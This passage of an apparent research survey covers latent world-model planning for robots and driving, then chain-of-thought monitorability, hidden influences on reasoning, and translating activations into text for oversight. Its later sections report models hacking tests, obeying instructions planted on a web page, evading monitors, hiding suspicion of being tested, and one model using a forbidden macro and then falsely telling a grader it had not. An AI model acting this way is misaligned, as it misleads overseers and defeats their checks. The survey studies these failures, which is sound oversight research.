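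Latent bypass can't happen in this basic form of planning, because the image affects the action only through the predicted vectors. If those vectors were noise, the choice of plan would be random. Many newer systems add a learned policy that proposes the plans, in which case the predictions may matter much less.

### LeCun's case for predicting representations

Yann LeCun proposed JEPAs in 2022 as a basis for this kind of planning. According to *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026), LeCun argues against predicting pixels because two pictures of the same thing can differ in hundreds of pixels due to lighting, texture or compression. A model that has to reproduce every pixel uses much of its capacity on such details. A JEPA only has to predict its encoder's own vectors, so the encoder can leave these details out. For example, to predict the vector for a car's wheels from a view of its hood, the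 model has to recognise a car, but it doesn't need the exact pattern of reflections.

LeCun also argues that predicting the next word mostly means modelling how people communicate, because language is already a compressed record of what they know. Predicting video, in his view, requires a model to learn that objects persist, block each other from view and move in regular ways.

The argument about pixels concerns what a model should learn to predict and has little to do with tokens, since pixel values can be continuous too. It also depends on the predictable parts of a scene being the useful ones. When a model plans how to move a mug, the mug's wobble is important despite being hard to predict, and a perfectly predictable patterned tablecloth is irrelevant. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that JEPAs can favour distractions that persist over time.

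### Collapse to a constant vector

Models that predict their own vectors also have a problem that pixel models don't. Training minimises the distance between the predicted vector and the encoder's vector for the next image, and the encoder can make that distance zero by giving every image the same vector. In the mug example, the present and the goal would then have the same vector, so every plan would get a perfect score and the planner couldn't choose between them.

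One way to prevent collapse is to take an encoder that has already learned from other data and freeze it. Another is to penalise the encoder when its vectors are too alike. LeWorldModel uses a penalty called SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|P(z_t,a_t) - z_{t+1}\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T\big(Z u^{(m)}\big)$$

Here $Z$ is a batch of vectors, each $u^{(m)}$ is a random direction, and $T$ measures how much the batch's positions along that direction differ from a standard bell curve. Identical vectors have the same position along every direction, so they get a large penalty. If the vectors follow a bell curve in every direction, they are also spread evenly through the whole space. Maes and colleagues check 1,024 random directions and find that only the weight $\lambda$ needs tuning.

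Fu and colleagues measured the effect of SIGReg on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. A linear formula could recover 95% of the variation in the block's state from LeWorldModel's vectors with SIGReg, and none of it without SIGReg.

Even when a model avoids collapsing to a constant vector, its representations can stop responding to actions, a subtler collapse described in *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). All plans then lead to the same predicted future, so the planner again has no basis for choosing.

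### V-JEPA 2 on physical robots

V-JEPA 2, trained mainly on internet video, remains the best-known test of latent planning on physical robots. Its robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, keeps the video encoder frozen and adds a 300-million-parameter predictor trained on short recordings of a Franka robot arm, including failed attempts. The encoder turns each image into a 16 by 16 grid of vectors, about 360,000 numbers in all. Each action is seven numbers describing the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening.

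*V-JEPA 2* (2025) compares it with Octo, a VLA that imitates recorded movements and can also take a picture as its goal. Both ran on Franka arms with a single low-resolution camera, in two laboratories that were not in the robot data. The figures are percentages of successful trials, with ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
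| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 |

Even with so few trials, the differences in picking and placing are too large to be chance. But the experimenters did part of the planning themselves. For each pick-and-place trial, they supplied three pictures showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The system switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. The experimenters also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

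In the tests with reported planning times, the search planned only one action at a time, with a maximum movement of about 13 centimetres, and took 16 seconds per action. π0, which produces movements directly, takes about a tenth of a second to generate one second of motion.

### Faster planning on simulated tasks

Most of the 2026 results come from much smaller models tested on simulated tasks. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. Maes and colleagues evaluated it on four tasks that later papers have adopted: Push-T, Reacher (moving a two-jointed arm into a given pose), Cube (moving a cube with a simulated robot arm) and TwoRoom (steering a dot from one room to another).

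LeWAM adds a policy to this design. One network with about 17 million parameters learns to encode images, predict the effects of actions and generate actions by flow matching, the method π0 uses. It plans by sampling action sequences from its policy and adjusting them by gradient descent to bring the predicted result closer to the goal.

Fu and colleagues report that LeWAM averaged 89.7% success on contact-rich tasks, such as hanging up a tool, compared with 28.6% for LeWorldModel. In these tests, the goal was 25 steps away and the planner had 50 steps to reach it. On four tasks with goals 100 steps away, success rose from 10.9% to 46.2%. LeWAM also planned 32 times faster.

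Most of LeWAM's gain over LeWorldModel probably comes from its policy. LeWorldModel's search starts from random movements, while LeWAM's starts from movements like those in its training data, which include expert demonstrations. On four tasks, LeWAM's policy succeeded 86.7% of the time without planning. Adding planning improved the result on Push-T by 14.7 points.

LeWAM's planning results all come from simulation. In the same paper's physical trials, the robot followed the policy directly, without planning. It succeeded in 30 of 90 trials across three tasks, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, and 26 for π0.5.

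*Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for the search. It also starts from a learned proposal, but it predicts the end of each complete plan in one step, without computing the vectors in between. With 100 candidates, five rounds of refinement and five-part plans, an ordinary search makes 2,505 predictions, while Fast-JEPA makes 505, plus five calls to the network that proposes actions.

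Fast-JEPA averaged 96.50% success over the four standard tasks and took 10.88 milliseconds per plan, compared with 82.42% and 730 milliseconds for LeWorldModel in the same evaluation. However, GC-IDM, which computes actions directly from the current and goal vectors without a search, scored 96.33%. The difference between Fast-JEPA and GC-IDM is smaller than the variation between training runs, so these tasks have become too easy to show whether searching works better than a good policy.

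Zhang and colleagues also tested Fast-JEPA on harder versions of the tasks, without retraining the model. It succeeded in 73.83% of trials when the target or the surroundings changed during the task, and in 87.67% when planning time counted towards a deadline. Fast planning is useful in these tasks because a slow planner may finish its plan after the goal has moved.

### Choosing a path for a car

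*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests latent planning on recordings of real traffic. The model encodes the last two seconds of video from the front camera alone, predicts the vectors that each of 256 possible paths would lead to over the next four seconds, and picks the path that ends closest to a goal image.

The goal image is the frame the camera recorded four seconds later. A car on the road would not have this image, which also shows how the human driver responded to traffic. Zhu and colleagues chose this set-up to measure the world model separately from any driving policy, so the results don't show how well the system could drive on its own.

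On 12,146 test scenes, with goals about 20 metres away on average, the chosen path ended 4.0 metres from the right place. With 8,192 candidate paths, the error fell to 2.8 metres, mostly along the direction of travel, but planning time rose from 0.8 to 18.2 seconds. The larger search also raised a driving score that includes safety from 67.3 to 72.9. Systems trained to imitate human drivers score higher without access to the future, including one at 91.7. Part of the gap may arise because the distance to a goal image doesn't measure whether the path hits a pedestrian.

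The amount of detail in the vectors also mattered. LeWorldModel, which uses one vector for each image, missed by 14.6 metres. It was also at a disadvantage because its image encoder was trained on ten hours of driving video, while the other models started with a pretrained one. AD-E2E-JEPA compresses the patches to a sixteenth of their number. In a smaller test of 100 scenes, two models that keep a vector for every patch did about as well, but took more than 90 seconds per scene.

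### Pixels, features and Denoising Predictive Coding

Outside JEPA research, most world models generate video. According to *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* (animajumdar, 2026), robotics mainly used such models in early 2026. A robot can generate a video of the task going well and work out which actions would produce it, or it can use the model to search over actions as a latent planner does.

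*V-JEPA 2* compares V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, in one of the two laboratories. Cosmos took four minutes per action to test 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to test 800, making it about 150 times faster per candidate. Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%.

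The speed advantage is convincing, but the difference in success is harder to interpret because the planner tried a tenth as many candidates with Cosmos and, as far as the V-JEPA team knew, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before. Cosmos also generates compressed vectors that a decoder turns into video, and the planner measured the distance to the goal in that compressed space, so the comparison isn't strictly between pixels and vectors. Cosmos's vectors had to preserve enough detail to rebuild the picture, while V-JEPA 2's only had to be predictable.

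Other models predict the features of an existing image encoder. DINO-world, which Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) describe in *Back to the Features*, predicts the DINOv2 features of future video frames. It outperformed earlier models at forecasting the position and distance of objects. With further training on recorded actions, it can also be used for planning.

Making vectors easier to predict helps only up to a point. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) adds a latent-prediction loss to a video world model that works on DINOv2 features. Giving this loss a weight of 0.1 improved every measure. Raising the weight to 0.7 cut the latent prediction error from 0.156 to 0.026, but a standard measure of the difference between generated and real videos rose from 21.5 to 56.2. The vectors probably became more predictable partly by losing content, a milder effect of the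 same pressure that causes collapse.

*Denoising Predictive Coding* (Kwak, 4 December 2026) combines video generation with a JEPA. Most JEPA planners make one prediction for each action, so they tend to average the possible outcomes when a scene could develop in several ways. Video generators avoid this by starting from random noise, as LatentLM does, but they usually work in a compressed space that was fixed before they learned how scenes change. Kwak's method trains the encoder and the generator together to remove noise from future vectors, given the past ones.

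On real driving and navigation data, this method outperformed both using a frozen representation and making a single prediction. A robot model built on it, trained from scratch on 4,500 hours of robot data, performed about as well as recent VLAs despite having far fewer parameters. These results suggest that a model can generate several possible futures and still learn an abstract representation, so LeCun's argument against predicting pixels needn't be an argument against generative models.

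The choice between pixels and vectors may also matter less than the training data. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) trained both kinds of model on standard tasks and then gave them new goals with the same planner. One new task, Avoid-T, uses the Push-T scene but requires the agent to steer around the block. Both kinds of model failed, even though every position and movement had appeared in training and only the combinations were new.

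The likely cause is that the demonstrators nearly always moved towards the block. A model can be accurate on such recordings by predicting movement towards the block regardless of the input action. Performance also dropped when Nam and colleagues gave predictors the true positions of all objects instead of images, so better visual representations alone won't solve the problem. This is a serious weakness because the main reason to plan with a world model is to handle goals that a policy hasn't practised.

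### Distant goals

Errors accumulate when a model feeds its own predictions back in, as they do in a chain of latent tokens. Replanning while the robot moves limits these errors, but the planner still has to compare distant outcomes before the robot starts. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) finds that predictions deteriorate faster when a model learns from images than when it receives the true physical state. One reason is that its vectors record speed less accurately than position. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices per step, there are 100,000 five-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans.

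Distance to the goal can also be a poor measure of progress. To move a mug to the right, a gripper that starts on the mug's right must first go left, which makes the scene look less like the goal picture. A planner that considers only a few steps will reject that movement. The intermediate pictures in the V-JEPA 2 trials solved this problem by giving the planner a nearer goal it could approach directly.

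*LeMario* (Bai, 2026) tests a version of LeWorldModel trained on the video game Super Mario Bros. The model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines, and the planner brought Mario within two and five pixels of nearby goals. But when given only a single picture of a distant goal, the planner couldn't reliably get Mario past the first large obstacle.

A planner can find intermediate goals itself. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to propose scenes reachable from the current one and another to find the actions that lead to them. This improved performance by 135% over single-level planning in navigation and manipulation tasks. The intermediate goals are vectors, but they serve the same purpose as the written subtasks in Google's robots.

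### Pictures as goals, and the missing comparison with language

All these planners need a picture of the desired result, or its vector. A picture shows precisely where things should end up, which helps when position matters, but it also specifies irrelevant details. Hundreds of arrangements would satisfy "put the mug in the sink", but a photograph shows only one, so the planner's score gets worse if the mug's handle points a different way. A picture of the result also can't express a condition on how to get there, such as not spilling the coffee.

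*V-JEPA 2* leaves specifying goals in language to future work. The models from 2026 have made little further progress. LeWAM learns one task on one robot and can't take language instructions. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), which describes a different model also called LeWAM, lists slow planning and the need for a goal as its remaining problems.

This also limits what the experiments can show about a shared space. The planner compares two camera images using the same encoder, and that encoder does not process text. To accept a sentence as a goal, the system would need either a text encoder whose vectors match those of the finished scene or an image generator that draws the scene first. π0.7 already takes generated images of its subtasks as input, but it does not do this kind of search. *ThinkJEPA* instead combines language and latent prediction by using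 a VLM's features to guide a JEPA's forecasts.

Nobody appears to have compared a latent planner with one that predicts outcomes in words on the same tasks. Octo and π0.5, the robot models in the comparisons above, output movements directly without writing predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Ding, 2026) does present language world models, which were trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions and reason in text to predict how a software agent's environment will respond. But much of that environment is already text, so a written prediction loses little, and nobody has tested a latent planner on those tasks.

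A fair test would give two planners the same robot, candidate actions and time limit. One would score predicted vectors, and the other would score written predictions such as "the mug is upright in the sink". The planner using written predictions would almost certainly do badly at choosing between two grips a centimetre apart, but it might do well at choosing what to pick up first, which people decided for V-JEPA 2.

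## Evidence on language as the means of instruction and checking

Language lets a person set a goal without supplying a picture of the finished scene. They can also read a robot's written plan and correct it before the arm moves, for example if it names the wrong mug. Supporters of latent computation accept this advantage. Yu and colleagues describe text as readable and verifiable, and say that the numbers in a vector seldom correspond to anything a person would recognise.

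Researchers who work on latent computation concede that it is hard to evaluate, control and interpret. For example, an overseer can change "red mug" to "blue mug" in a written chain of thought, but has no obvious way to make the same edit when the reasoning is held in four latent vectors.

Text is only a better check if it contains what decided the answer, and it often doesn't.

### What people can catch in a chain of thought

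*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argues for reading models' written reasoning and gives two reasons why this might work. On hard problems, a transformer needs the text as working memory. On easier problems, it may still tend to write out its reasoning. Only the second reason applies to a model with a latent loop, because the loop can serve as working memory in place of text.

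According to the paper, models that exploited flaws in their tests wrote phrases such as "Let's hack", and one that obeyed instructions planted on a web page wrote that it was transferring money "because the website instructed me to". An automated monitor that reads such text can catch misbehaviour that is hard to detect from actions alone.

The paper acknowledges that harmful reasoning could take place in the hidden states while the text looks innocent, and that some dangerous actions need little reasoning at all. If a company rewards reasoning that looks safe, the model may also learn to write safe-looking text without changing what it does. The paper makes no recommendation about showing chains of thought to users, because complaints could push companies towards that kind of training. It does recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider going back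 to an earlier version of a model if monitorability declines.

Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A faithful chain of thought gives the real causes of an answer, while a monitorable one only has to contain enough information for a reader to detect a particular kind of behaviour. For example, a chain could leave out why the model preferred one programming style to another and still show that the model planned to cheat.

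### Measurements since 2025

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced 13 evaluations across 24 environments. Some change the model's situation and test whether a monitor can detect the effect from the written reasoning. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitors did better when researchers asked the model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the model's reasoning for its replies.

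Recent models have become harder to monitor. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI measured a similar decline in monitorability, finding GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Claude result weakens the argument from necessity, because Claude can now solve problems without the written reasoning they once required.

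Some details make the Astra result less alarming. OpenAI bases its warning about evasion mostly on tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor. It found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, so a model can become harder to check even as its behavior improves.

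Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes safety experts who worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent its reported use of repeated layers set for other companies. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. In controlled tests so far, repeating layers more times made written reasoning less revealing only on some tasks. The example of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that greater capability can also make written reasoning less revealing, whatever the architecture.

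### Symbols that steer a model without appearing in its reasoning

Images can affect a model's answer without affecting its written reasoning. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three VLMs a standard programming exercise: visit every item in a branching structure in order. A program can do this with recursion, in which a function calls itself, or with a loop, and both are equally valid. The researchers added a picture of a simple coloured shape, told the model to look at it, and sampled 20 solutions.

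Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never used recursion without a picture, but always used it with a red heart. Gemini 3.1 Pro used recursion in 40% of its solutions without a picture and in 90% with a yellow tick. For Claude, the heart worked as well as a direct written instruction to use recursion.

The models evidently recognised the shapes, because scrambling the pixels or turning a shape on its side weakened the effect, and neither random noise nor ordinary photographs pushed the models towards recursion. Across 288 combinations of shape and colour, the correlation between a picture's effect and that of a caption such as "an image of a yellow heart" was only −0.05 to 0.31. An auditor who read a transcript with captions in place of images would therefore miss much of the pictures' influence.

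Tartaglini and colleagues then checked whether the written reasoning treated the symbol as relevant. Claude produced no reasoning text in this test. For the other two models, the table gives the percentage of reasoning texts that treated the symbol as relevant.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol changed the model's behaviour | 25.0 | 50.4 |
| Symbol made no difference | 19.3 | 74.7 |

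GPT-5.4's text described the symbol as influential more often when it had no effect than when it had one. Gemini's text was almost as uninformative, and it described the symbol as irrelevant in 71.5% of the cases where the symbol counted as influential. Gemini's figures are less reliable because a shift of ten percentage points was enough for a symbol to count as influential. If each rate came from 20 solutions, as in the main test, chance alone would produce a shift that large for about half of the symbols that had no effect. GPT-5.4 never used recursion without a picture, so chance is a much weaker explanation for its results.

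Telling the models to look at the picture could also have implied that the picture was important. When the researchers inserted pictures without mentioning them, the most effective symbols still raised the use of recursion by 100 percentage points for Claude, 60 for Gemini and 50 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's reasoning never mentioned the picture.

The result shows that a model's written reasoning can leave out things that shaped its answer. But choosing between two valid solutions takes little reasoning, so the experiment doesn't contradict the claim that models have to write out their reasoning on hard problems.

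Earlier studies of faithfulness cited by Tartaglini and colleagues found that chains of thought often omit cues that drove the answer, and that VLMs mention image cues even less often than text cues. Some VLMs also write that they are re-examining an image when they aren't. Pictures don't seem to be a good substitute for language as an interface, because the drawings that worked best for communication between models were often hard for people to understand.

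### Translating vectors into text

If the written reasoning leaves something out, researchers can try to read the vectors directly. Some latent systems learn their latent tokens together with a decoder, such as Fast-ThinkAct's verbaliser, which turns a robot's latent plan into words. Joint training encourages vectors that can be decoded, but the robot acts on the vectors, not the decoded text. The part of the network that produces movements could use information that the text leaves out. Fast-ThinkAct's training also rewards latent tokens that make good plans more likely, so its verbaliser might output a sensible plan even when the robot is about to do something else.

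A translator can also learn to read a model that has already finished its training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy, the verbaliser $V$, receives one hidden state $h$ and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training minimises the error

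$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - R(V(h))\big\|^2$$

The idea is that if another model can rebuild a vector from a description, the description must contain most of what is in the vector. The score is the share of variation explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average vector and 1 if it makes no errors. After initial training on written summaries, the models scored 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8, so even the best descriptions missed about a fifth of the variation.

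The translations included things that the models hadn't written. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and registered the mismatch as it replied. A separate method, which traces how parts of the network affect the output, confirmed that Claude had computed the answer in advance.

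Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations contained such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned the suspicion in its own text. The translations also contained such signs in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. This is good evidence that translations can provide information that a chain of thought doesn't, though nobody can directly observe what the model believed.

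### How a translation can be fluent and wrong

A verbaliser is a language model, so it writes plausible sentences whatever vector it receives. The training loss penalises a false detail only if that detail makes the rebuilt vector worse. Suppose a hidden state records a mug behind the kettle but not its colour. The verbaliser might write "a blue mug", and if the reconstructor ignores "blue", the loss does not penalise the error.

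Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many mistakes of this kind. For a passage about Korean historical records, one translation included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

A translator can also answer from its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier translation methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, and compared them with a model that received the original text and the question but no hidden states. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

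| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, with a specially trained translator | 64 | 61 |
| Hidden states, with no special training | 38 | 27 |
| The original text only | 64 | 68 |

A translator could therefore do well on this test without learning anything about the other model's internal processing. When Li and colleagues gave the translator knowledge that the other model lacked, it often made up answers from that knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a newer method that has passed other tests, but they acknowledge that a model with access to the full input would probably do well on their training evaluations too.

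A translator works better when it is a copy of the model it reads. In Li and colleagues' tests, a trained translator answered 79% of the currency questions when reading hidden states from its own model, while a Ministral translator reading Llama's hidden states answered none. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this kind of advantage comes from a shared representational space and isn't evidence of self-knowledge. A robot company would therefore probably need to train a new translator for each model, and perhaps for each major update.

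Even an accurate translation of latent tokens may describe something the model doesn't use. Aswal and colleagues decoded intermediate results from the latent tokens of CODI, a model that had learned to compress written arithmetic into vectors. They did the same with a control model that had fixed placeholders and passed no vectors between steps. The decoded contents matched correct intermediate results more often in the control, but the control solved only 26.4% of the problems, compared with 41.8% for CODI.

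Several tests can help to tell a good translation from a merely plausible one:

- **Compare it with the input alone.** If a model can produce the same description from the original text, the translation hasn't revealed anything about internal processing.
- **Delete a claim and rebuild the vector.** On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge any single claim.
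- **Look for repetition.** Claims that recurred in the translations of neighbouring hidden states were more likely to be true.
- **Edit the translation and see whether the behaviour changes.** This is the most direct test of whether the model uses the content described.
- **Plant a secret.** In one trial, an AI auditor had to find the hidden aim of a deliberately misaligned model. Auditors with translations could do so without access to the model's training data, while other tools had not reliably made this possible.

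For the editing test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The translation suggested that Claude was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and rebuilt a vector from each version. With $z$ for the original description, $z'$ for the edited one and $\alpha$ for the strength of the change, they replaced the hidden state $h$ with

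$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{R(z') - R(z)}{\|R(z') - R(z)\|}$$

When the edit was strong enough, the rabbit no longer appeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd. Still, an invented description would probably not have changed the rhyme as predicted.

Translation also takes a lot of computation, because the method writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state. Translating every position of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Lindsey writes that turning internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic now uses such tools in its production monitors, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

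These translators have mainly been tested on language models working with text, so there is little evidence of how well they translate latent tokens that represent a photograph or a robot's next grip. Those tokens may be harder to translate because exact positions and individual faces are hard to describe in words. For example, a translator could report that a robot plans to pick up a mug but miss that its gripper is two centimetres too far to the left. Modal aphasia is another reason for caution, since a model can use stored information to draw an image but describe that information wrongly.

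### Commands that don't change the behaviour

Language works for giving instructions only if the wording changes what the system does. In Xie and Alanwar's simulation, the robot policy followed commands almost perfectly except when the layout of the scene suggested a different task, in which case it always ignored them. Its training data may explain this. If mugs always go in the sink in the recordings, a policy can predict the right movement from the camera image alone, so training does little to make it use the words. Latent bypass seems to have a similar cause.

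An ordinary success rate can hide this failure. A robot trained on those recordings would score well on "put the mug in the sink" and still use the sink when someone asked for the shelf. Recording several commands for the same scene would require the robot to use the wording to choose an action, and would show whether it does. Changing the goal without checking that the robot can perform the new task is a less precise test. π0.5 failed most LIBERO-PRO trials with changed goals, but it may have understood some of the new goals and failed at the movements.

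π0-FAST followed instructions better than π0, although neither model writes out a plan. The apparent reason is that π0-FAST's training disturbed the VLM less. How a robot is trained may therefore matter more for following instructions than whether it plans in words or in vectors.

Language models can also disregard plain instructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the translation of a hidden state so that it described a penalty instead, Claude gave odd numbers more often. But the effect depended on the size of the reward and apparently didn't occur through Anthropic's public interface.

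In a more worrying case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a stored sequence of commands, in a training task that prohibited them, then added a line to its program stating that it had not. The translations suggested that it was trying to mislead the grader, but its written output showed no sign of this, so a person relying on the text alone would have seen only the false statement.

### Text throughout, checkpoints or translation

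A designer who wants people to be able to check a multimodal model has three broad options, which can also be combined.

| Arrangement | What people can read | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Text throughout | Every written step | Influences missing from the text; delay |
| Latent work with text checkpoints | Goals and decisions at set points | Hidden work between checkpoints; later steps that ignore the text |
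| Latent work with translation on demand | A description of any chosen vector | Invented details; cost; finding out too late |

Reasoning in text throughout gives the most material to check, and it is the only one of the three approaches with a substantial record of catching misbehaviour. Checking the text works best when the task is hard enough that the model needs to write out its reasoning. It works less well for detecting small influences from visual input, and as models improve, they need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks.

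Written checkpoints are useful if the later work depends on them. In Google's two-part robot system, the planner outputs only text, so a person can read or change the plan before the action model receives it, though the change will affect the robot only if the action model follows instructions. In a design such as Recycler, which also passes hidden states forward, a written checkpoint could be a summary that the model doesn't need. Researchers could test this by clearing the latent state at each checkpoint and letting the model continue from the text. If performance didn't drop, the text would contain enough for the rest of the task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* treats the conditions under which such hybrids would keep some of the reasoning visible as an open question.

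Checkpoints that are far apart cause little delay, but everything the system decides between them stays hidden. This matters a great deal when a software agent can move money between two checkpoints, but hardly at all when a robot chooses a grip, because a person can watch the arm.

A latent system can stay as it is if its reasoning is translated into text only when needed. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate reasoning that people can no longer read. It also calls for evidence that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe without its written reasoning, since a monitor that reads only text would miss reasoning that was never written down. At 500 tokens per vector, describing a latent plan of six vectors would take about 3,000 tokens, while the written plans it replaces averaged about 250. Translating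 every plan would therefore use far more computation than writing the plans as text. Translating a small sample, or the plans made just before an accident, would be practical.

For robots, text checkpoints at each subtask currently look like the best compromise, with translation as a second check on what happens in between. If the two disagreed, people would at least know where to look. The case for using text throughout is stronger for agents whose mistakes can't be seen from outside, because the tools that would replace it still produce made-up details. These judgements rest on separate studies of different systems. Nobody appears to have trained one model in all three ways, planted the same faults in each version and counted how many a human overseer could find.
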